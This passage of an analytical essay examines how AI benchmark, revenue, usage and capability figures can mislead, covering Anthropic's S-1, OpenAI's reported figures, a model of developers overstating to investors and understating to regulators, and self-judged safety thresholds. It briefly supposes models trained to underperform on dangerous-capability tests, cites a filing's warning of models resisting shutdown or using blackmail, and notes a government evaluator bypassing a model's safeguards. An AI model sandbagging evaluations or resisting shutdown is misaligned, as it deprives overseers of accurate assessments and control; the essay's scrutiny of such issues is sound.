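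The mix of prompts also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the remaining three were ranked in the wrong order, because the retired model's old results no longer reflected the tasks the others faced. The University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them* reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a newer model could look stronger than it was.

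Voters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study rising standards, because many of the models are fixed versions that the public judged over many months. Stricter voters would choose "both are bad" more often, but the ranking would barely reflect this because both models in a contest face the same voter.

Independent indices are better for this purpose. Epoch AI gives Maverick 132 points on its index, and the best model now has 173. Maverick has fallen from 15th place to 160th of 248. It scores 28% on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense puzzles, where the best score is 95%. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, it scores 0% and the best score is 96%. Maverick was not the leading model in April 2025, so part of each gap already existed then. Contamination in any of the benchmarks an index combines also affects the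 index. But a developer would have to inflate scores on many tests at once to move it far, and leaked questions in one benchmark cannot explain gains on all the others.

The clearest confirmation that models have improved comes from tests that keep their questions unpublished and hold the harness fixed. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that Anthropic model in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September. Chance differences among variants cannot explain a rise of 62 points, and neither can OpenAI's special harness, which was not used for this score. Developers had six months to practise on similar games, so some of the gain may be specific to this kind of puzzle.

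On coding benchmarks, large differences in score are better evidence of ability than small ones. A model that solves most of SWE-bench Verified can clearly do work that a model solving a tenth of it cannot, even allowing for leaked answers. But memorised fixes, a better harness or luck in choosing the final variant could each explain a rise from 80% to 85%.

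## Revenue, usage and adoption figures

A developer can present its results favourably in the table it publishes with a new model, so many investors and forecasters look at what customers pay instead. A business that spends $100,000 a year on an AI model presumably finds it useful, and has no reason to make the developer look good. Investors then multiply revenue to estimate a company's value. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* applies multiples of 15 to 30 to OpenAI's reported annualised revenue of $40 billion, which gives a valuation of $600 billion to $1.2 trillion. At those multiples, a definition of revenue that adds $1 billion to the figure adds $15 billion to $30 billion to the valuation.

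Forecasters read the same figures as evidence that models can do work worth paying for. The listing document of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly supports this. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic’s S-1*, quotes the company as saying that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of revenue in the September quarter. This suggests that customers want the newest models, but they would also move to them if Anthropic made them the default or retired the old ones.

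Revenue also depends on supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic has consistently had more demand than computing capacity. Part of any rise in its revenue may therefore reflect when new chips arrived rather than how much its models improved.

Private companies can choose which sales figure to announce. US accounting rules define revenue, but private companies generally do not have to publish their accounts, and the rules do not define the annualised figures that AI companies usually quote.

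### Five figures for one company's sales

Booked revenue is what a company earned in a period under accounting rules, which generally treat revenue as earned when the company delivers the service. A run rate is sales from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is supposed to include only sales that the company expects to repeat, such as subscriptions, but companies and investors often use the term for any annualised figure.

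A developer can report sales through a partner gross or net. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to an AI model and the cloud company keeps $25, the developer reports either $100 in gross revenue and a $25 cost, or $75 in net revenue. US accounting rules base the choice on control. A company that controls the service until the customer receives it reports the gross amount, while an agent reports only its share. Two developers with different contracts can therefore report similar sales differently within the rules.

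Suppose a company has monthly sales of $10 million in the first quarter, $20 million in the second, $40 million in the third and $80 million in the fourth. It sells everything through partners that keep 25% of the price.

| Figure | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, gross | 3 × (10 + 20 + 40 + 80) | 450 |
| Booked revenue, net | 450 × 0.75 | 337.5 |
| Run rate, gross | 80 × 12 | 960 |
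| Run rate, net | 960 × 0.75 | 720 |
| ARR, gross, if half of December's sales are subscriptions | 40 × 12 | 480 |

All five figures are correct, although the largest is 2.8 times the smallest. The gap between $450 million and $960 million is due only to the company's growth during the year. The run rate will accurately forecast next year's revenue if sales stay at $80 million a month, but it will be double the actual revenue if customers cut their spending to $40 million a month.

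### The OpenAI and Anthropic figures

Anthropic published revenue run rates when it announced funding rounds and partnerships, and Willison (2026) collected these statements. The company then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the American public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the annual revenue from the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the first amendment to the filing, which added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) covers the second, which added a new run rate.

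OpenAI's accounts are still private. The company confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June and said, "we expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI should list by early 2027. Until then, its revenue series consists of statements by its chief financial officer and press reports, including one from Axios that relied on unnamed sources.

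| Company | Period or date | Amount | What it measures | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | Booked revenue | Anthropic, S-1 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Booked revenue | Anthropic, S-1 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Booked revenue | Anthropic, S-1 |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Run rate | Anthropic, announcement |
| Anthropic | 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Run rate | Anthropic, announcement |
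| Anthropic | 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Run rate | Anthropic, announcement |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Run rate | Anthropic, announcement |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Booked revenue | Anthropic, amended S-1 |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Booked revenue | Anthropic, amended S-1 |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Run rate | Anthropic, amended S-1 |
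| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Annualised revenue | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Annualised revenue | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Annualised revenue | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | ARR | Axios, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Whole of 2026 | About $36 billion | Expected revenue | Press reports |

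American securities rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1, so an auditor has presumably checked Anthropic's figures for 2023 to 2025. Rijo notes that the 2026 interim accounts are unaudited. The run rate has had even less scrutiny. Ehsan reports that Anthropic cautions that nobody has independently verified it, and that it is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under accounting rules.

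The filing does at least give a formula:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees from the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Multiplying revenue from a 28-day period by thirteen gives an annual estimate based on 364 days. Every 28-day period contains exactly four of each weekday, which matters for a product people use mainly at work. The more common method, multiplying one calendar month's revenue by twelve, gives an estimate 11% higher for a 31-day month than for February at the same daily sales.

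A short period also gives unusual customers a lot of weight. Willison cites an anonymous account, published by Axios, of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to a run rate, more than a tenth of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May.

### Checking run rates against the accounts

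Booked revenue provides a check on the figures Anthropic announced while it was private. Subtracting second-quarter revenue from the total for the first half of 2026 leaves $4.73 billion for January to March. If the run rate had grown steadily from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion on 6 April, first-quarter revenue would have been about $4.1 billion. The booked figure is higher, so this comparison gives no sign that Anthropic inflated its announcements. Willison had reached a similar view in May, arguing that false figures in a funding announcement would be securities fraud and that the S-1 would expose them.

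The October figure is harder to assess. Third-quarter revenue annualises to $67.8 billion, and Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September. These figures are centred a month apart, on mid-August and mid-September, which suggests growth of roughly 5% a month. The run rate then rose 14% in October, just before Anthropic priced its shares.

Anthropic stood to gain from a strong October, but that is weak evidence that it gamed the figures. The new models it released in September and people's return to work after the summer could also explain the strong month. The fourth-quarter accounts will provide a test, because sales would total about $20.4 billion for the quarter if they stayed at October's rate.

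OpenAI's figures are less consistent. Its annualised revenue would have had to rise 75% in under seven weeks to get from $40 billion in mid-August to $70 billion in late September. Even if growth had then stopped, revenue for 2026 would be about $42 billion, well above the $36 billion that OpenAI reportedly expected. The forecast may have been out of date, the sources may have been wrong, or the $70 billion may include contracts for services OpenAI has not yet delivered, which some companies count as recurring revenue.

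Mixing definitions also makes it easy to exaggerate growth. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is almost 18 times its booked revenue for 2025, but the run rate itself grew ninefold in ten months, and booked revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reported a slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Booked revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third.

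Some of this revenue is not evidence of ordinary adoption. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. Anthropic would lose revenue from these customers if it enforced its terms.

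### The partners' share

Cloud companies handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic reports these sales gross, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that of each dollar a partner sells, "Anthropic counts the whole $1". Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic includes the partners' cut in its sales and marketing costs.

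Net revenue can be estimated from the filing. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the earlier period they were at most $120 million, the total for sales, marketing and partnerships. Fees in the first half of 2026 were therefore about $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion, which makes net revenue about $13.5 billion, 17% less than the gross figure of $16.3 billion. If the same proportion applies to the October run rate, $81 billion gross is about $67 billion net.

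Press reports suggest that OpenAI counts as revenue only its own share of what Microsoft sells on its behalf, but there are no public accounts to confirm this. If the reports are right, the same customer spending produces a larger headline figure for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and anyone ranking the two companies needs to correct for the difference.

The choice between gross and net revenue matters much less for growth. Partners' fees come to roughly 35% of the sales made through cloud companies. If that rate had applied in 2023, the shift towards partner sales since then would have made gross revenue grow about 16% more than net revenue. Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue grew several hundredfold.

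The partnerships also make the cloud companies' figures, which investors use as another sign of demand for AI, harder to interpret. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which spends heavily on their computing services. Ehsan points out that some of the investment returns to them as cloud revenue, and that it is hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

### How a figure changes in retelling

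Arena, the company behind the chatbot leaderboard, announced an "annualized consumption run rate" above $30 million, which other pages have repeated as $30 million in revenue. However, a $30 million run rate requires only one month at $2.5 million, so a company that had just started selling could reach it with little total revenue. Consumption also refers to customers' use of the service, which may include use covered by free or discounted credits.

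Terms can change in this way without anyone intending to mislead. Arena chose an unusual term, perhaps because it was flattering or because it was accurate, and writers replaced it with one their readers knew. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, made a similar substitution when it listed Anthropic's "$47 billion ARR", although Anthropic had called the figure run-rate revenue.

That substitution matters because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, which customers can cut at any time, whereas readers may take "recurring" to mean thousands of annual subscriptions. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

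### Users, tokens and code

OpenAI has referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". The word "collective" suggests a total across several products, but it is unclear whether someone who uses two of them counts once or twice. Someone with separate accounts for home and work may also be counted twice. Even a perfect count of people would be a poor measure of how much they rely on AI, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who uses a model all day.

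Developers also publish the number of tokens their models process. Many customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The total measures how heavily people use the models better than a user count does, but it also depends on how the models work. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers a question uses 20 times as many as one that answers in 500. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may reread the whole history of its work at each step. If that history averages 50,000 tokens, a 20-step task requires the agent to process a million tokens. Token totals can therefore rise steeply while people ask for the same amount of help.

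The share of code that AI writes has become a popular sign of progress because it seems to show that AI is speeding up its own development. But companies measure it in different ways. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Earlier that year, Google researchers had published a measure that divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers typed, leaving out pasted text.

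In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions to its codebase" in September. The two figures may or may not use the same measure. If Claude made nine contributions of 20 lines each and an engineer made one of 820 lines, Claude would have written 90% of the contributions but only 18% of the lines.

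Mint also reports from the filing that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people wrote a tenth of that themselves, they would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as engineers contributed in total in 2024, which is hard to believe. Either Claude wrote closer to 98% of the code, or the two figures count code differently. Nor does 45 times as much code mean 45 times as much useful software. A model may write long programs where an engineer would have written short ones, and the share of code it writes doesn't measure the time people spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

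### A survey question that changed

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then broadened it to cover any business function, and the measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%. A plumbing company that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

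A chart that joins the two series shows adoption almost doubling within weeks, almost entirely because the Census Bureau switched to a broader question. The Bureau had no commercial interest in a higher figure, and the broader question is arguably better, because many businesses use AI for office work but not in what they produce. Researchers could multiply the old figures by 1.8 to make a continuous series, but they would have to assume that the ratio between the two answers had always been the same. It is safer to measure growth separately before and after the change.

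Official surveys have weaknesses too. An owner may not know what employees use, and a "yes" can mean anything from one trial to daily dependence. The Census figure also counts every business equally, whatever its size, so it can look very different from Anthropic's customer figures. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. The two results can both be right because large companies are a tiny fraction of all businesses.

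Anthropic's count of customers spending more than $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. The cutoff is arbitrary and the count comes from the seller, but the definition was the same at both dates, so a change in definition cannot explain the increase. Such changes do explain most of the jump in the Census series.

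## Overstating to investors, understating to regulators

Investors reward a developer for a high run rate and for a model that sounds unusually capable. A regulator who hears the same description of the model may impose extra duties, so the developer has a reason to describe it differently to each. This is a form of strategic disclosure, which means choosing what to reveal, when, and under which definition, to influence a particular audience.

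### One capability, two reports

A developer's model has true capability c. The developer reports c + i to investors and c − u to a regulator, where i is the overstatement and u is the understatement. Each point of overstatement earns the developer a, and each point of understatement saves it b.

Either audience may find out that its own report is false. The expected cost of this rises with the square of the error, at a rate s. Someone who sees both reports may also notice that they conflict, which adds a cost that rises with the square of the gap, at a rate t:

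net gain = a × i + b × u − (s/2) × (i² + u²) − (t/2) × (i + u)²

The developer does best where one more point of i or u costs exactly what it brings in:

a = s × i + t × (i + u)

b = s × u + t × (i + u)

Adding the two equations gives the gap between the reports, and subtracting them shows which report is further from the truth:

i + u = (a + b) / (s + 2t)

i − u = (a − b) / s

The reports differ whenever a + b is positive. The table uses the invented values c = 50, a = 6, b = 4 and s = 1.

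| Cost of conflicting reports (t) | Report to investors | Report to the regulator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| 12 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 0.4 |

At t = 12 the gap has almost closed, but both reports are too high because investors reward an extra point more than the regulator penalizes it. Letting the audiences compare reports makes the reports consistent but not accurate. Better checks on each report, by contrast, bring both close to the truth. If s rises to 10 while t stays at 0, the reports are 50.6 and 49.6.

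Whether people can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators depends on where the reports appear. Anyone can compare a stock-market filing with a published safety report, but hardly anyone can see both a private presentation to investors and a confidential notification to the European Commission.

### When silence is bad news

A developer can also say nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why silence should fail to hide poor quality. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a seller can prove its quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This unravelling continues until only the worst sellers are silent, and buyers are right to treat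 silence as bad news. By the same logic, a regulator should assume the worst about a developer that publishes no safety tests.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If disclosing costs each seller the equivalent of 10 points, a seller at 20 is left with 10, the same as the average of all sellers between 0 and 20, so everyone below 20 stays silent. Unravelling also stops early if buyers doubt that a seller has the information. If half the sellers do not know their own quality, and buyers cannot tell which half, informed sellers below about 41 can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

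An AI developer that describes its training data can help competitors and invite copyright claims. A developer that has not run an expensive test may not know the result.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs with other researchers, measures how much developers disclose. The researchers write 100 indicators of what a company could disclose and award a point for each one it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and about training compute, the basis of the European threshold.

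According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. The drop from 58 to 40 therefore does not mean that companies became that much more secretive.

The previous edition is more informative about why companies stay silent. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) asked developers for information directly, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. All eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 improved, though AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. Many companies apparently had little to hide on these points and had seen little benefit in publishing the information. If silence had always concealed bad news, a request from academics would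 probably not have produced so much disclosure.

A transparency score can become a target too. Every indicator is worth one point, so a company can collect points for harmless facts and withhold the one a regulator most needs. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle of the 2025 index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

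### Documented overstatement

Overstatement to investors and clients has led to several American cases, under the informal name "AI washing".

| Company | What the authorities say it did | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Claimed to use AI and client data to pick investments | $225,000 penalty | Settled, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | Made false claims about its use of AI | $175,000 penalty | Settled, March 2024 |
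| Presto Automation, restaurant technology | Claimed that its drive-through system removed the need for staff to take orders | No penalty | Settled, January 2025 |
| Nate, shopping app | Claimed that AI completed purchases that people were making by hand | Over $40 million raised from investors | Founder charged in 2025; pleaded not guilty |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced its settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions together. Neither company admitted or denied the allegations, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

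Nate is the most serious of the four cases. The US Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. Legal Newsline reports that the SEC brought a civil case at the same time. Prosecutors say Nate later built bots but used them alongside the manual workers. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the allegations remain unproven.

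All four cases depend on whether a company's AI did the work at all, which investigators can establish from records. None concerns a leading developer that exaggerated how capable a real model was. That would be much harder to prosecute because a developer can give a flattering impression using only correct numbers, as with launch benchmarks.

### Thinner evidence of understatement

The best-known precedent for deceiving a regulator's test is that of the carmaker Volkswagen. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide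 contained the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Volkswagen told both regulators and customers that its diesels were clean, so comparing the two messages would not have shown that the claim was false. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road. In the model's terms, they raised s but not t.

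An AI developer could mislead a regulator by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or by reporting a false figure. There appears to be no documented case of either. A developer could also get a low result by giving the model poor tools or few attempts, which outsiders would struggle to tell from an honest but hurried test.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers are honest. Reports to regulators are often confidential, and outsiders cannot test a model that the company has not released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

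Even official evaluators may have to take a developer's word. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's assurance may well have been true, so the episode does not show that the company understated the problem.

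### Leading 26% of the work without doubling the pace

In September 2026, Anthropic published two statements that seem to differ on how much AI contributes to its research and development. On 17 September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, by the company's own measurements, AI had not yet doubled the company's development speed in a lasting way. It added that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers.

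The 26% comes from a scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 ("leads"), Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 ("collaborates"), it does large parts of a task under close direction. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

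The share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of 1.35×. The overall pace depends at least as much on the larger group of tasks in which Claude collaborates. The speed-ups in the table are invented, and its calculations assume that the shares are shares of the time the work used to take and that the tasks are done one after another.

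| Type of work | Share | Speed-up, slow case | Speed-up, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26% | 5× | 5× |
| Claude collaborates | 64% | 1.4× | 2× |
| Less AI involvement | 10% | 1× | 1× |
| **All work** | 100% | **1.6×** | **2.1×** |

The 26% figure is therefore compatible with a pace above or below 2×. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

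Investors and officials could draw different conclusions from the two statements. Ghaffary, writing in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. An investor could read it as evidence of a growing lead. The 2× statement addressed a narrower question from Anthropic's safety framework, under which a dramatic acceleration would matter for the safeguards the company must have in place. An official who read only the system card could conclude that little had changed.

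The card also said that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. The tester, METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days. METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements can be true, but the card's might lead readers to think that METR had checked more than it did.

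### What METR found in November

On 5 November, METR published a longer study of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

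Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with wide uncertainty. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a pace of roughly 1.7×. September's statement could therefore still be correct, although the upper end of METR's range would put AI's contribution at about 2.4×.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence less leniently and thinks that Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and considers the result unsurprising.

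The estimate also depends on which models go into it. Anthropic had reported 1.7× in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one of these in July and another in August or September, so it had at least some of the relevant data by 22 September. It is unclear whether Anthropic included these models when it made its statement about 2×. Leaving them out because they would have raised the figure would be understatement, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic did so. The index may also exaggerate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

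Employees who used the best internal model gave much higher numbers in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. A company could quote "12 times" to investors and "no sustained doubling" to regulators, and have a source for both.

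Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. These are real disclosure costs, so unravelling fails here, because a company with embarrassing data would redact the same pages as one with valuable trade secrets. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety framework.

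The September statements therefore use different measures that favour different impressions, but they do not amount to documented gaming. Anthropic published both, so anyone could compare them, and it invited in the outsiders whose report made the tension more visible.

### A contract that turned on AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave OpenAI an incentive to overstate the capabilities of its technology. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology, but only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Declaring that it had achieved AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft.

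The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute over money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make it more precise. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

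Profits are harder to exaggerate than intelligence because auditors can check them, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. A company might sell a very capable model at a loss, or make large profits from a limited one with few competitors. The reported wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have claimed that ability years before it earned the money, and Microsoft could have disputed the claim until then.

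In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from a declaration, and gave it to a panel that must judge a concept on which experts disagree.

The trigger now seems to be gone. Under the terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, its licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI may still want to impress investors by claiming AGI, but under the published terms the claim would no longer change what it pays Microsoft.

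### When a warning advertises the product

Some warnings about a model's dangers can help its developer, contrary to the two-audience model's assumption that a developer gains when a regulator thinks its model is weak. A model that can break into a company's network is dangerous, but that ability also shows it is good with computers. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. That finding could give a regulator a reason to restrict the model and a security firm a reason to use it.

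In the model, b is then negative. With b = −3 and the other values unchanged, a developer whose audiences cannot compare reports would give 56 to investors and 53 to the regulator, overstating to both.

Anthropic's share-sale filing offers a partial test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic warns of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. The company was still expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion, so the warnings evidently did not deter investors.

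That does not show that Anthropic listed these risks as advertising. Companies can be sued for leaving known risks out of a filing, and an expert on share sales told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The filing also includes the risk that hackers could steal the company's data, which has no advertising value.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the same document in almost the opposite way. He argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, while presenting self-improving AI as the core of the business plan. If he is right, Anthropic stressed the capability to investors and played down its danger. This is one critic's interpretation, but it fits the basic model better than the idea that talk of danger attracts investors.

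The incentive also depends on what a warning obliges the developer to do. A general statement about existential risk creates no obligation and may even make the developer look more impressive. But a finding that a particular model has crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework can require it to add safeguards or delay a release. A company can therefore speak freely about the dangers of AI and still prefer a low score when its next model is tested against that threshold.

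## Capability thresholds that developers set and judge themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds are meant to track danger more directly than a compute count. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results, much as some banks use internal models to calculate their own capital requirements.

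A developer that sets and judges its own threshold also bears the threshold's costs. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened the monitoring of its models, which takes about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A threshold can also stop the company from selling a model's most valuable abilities.

### From definition to safeguard

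Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tests its models for the relevant knowledge and skills. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and how to respond. The safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

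The company makes a judgment at every step, and each one can affect its costs.

| Step | What the company judges | How the judgment could save it money |
|---|---|---|
| Define the capability | Which abilities count, and how much is too much | A higher threshold postpones the safeguards |
| Test the model | Which tests to run, with what tools and how many attempts | A weak test makes the model look safer |
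| Decide whether it has reached the threshold | What to conclude from unclear results | The company can treat doubt as a reason to proceed |
| Apply safeguards | Which measures are sufficient | Cheaper measures allow an earlier launch |

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows how the second step can go wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic ways of getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the added risk minimal. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests, and dropped a rule of thumb for how much compute to spend on drawing out a model's abilities.

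The explanation is plausible, and outsiders would probably never have learned of the three days if Anthropic had not reported them. But a company that falls short of its own requirement can rewrite it, which it could not do with a law.

Google DeepMind has similar freedom to adjust its "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but staff judge that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but the company makes that decision when it has a model waiting to be released.

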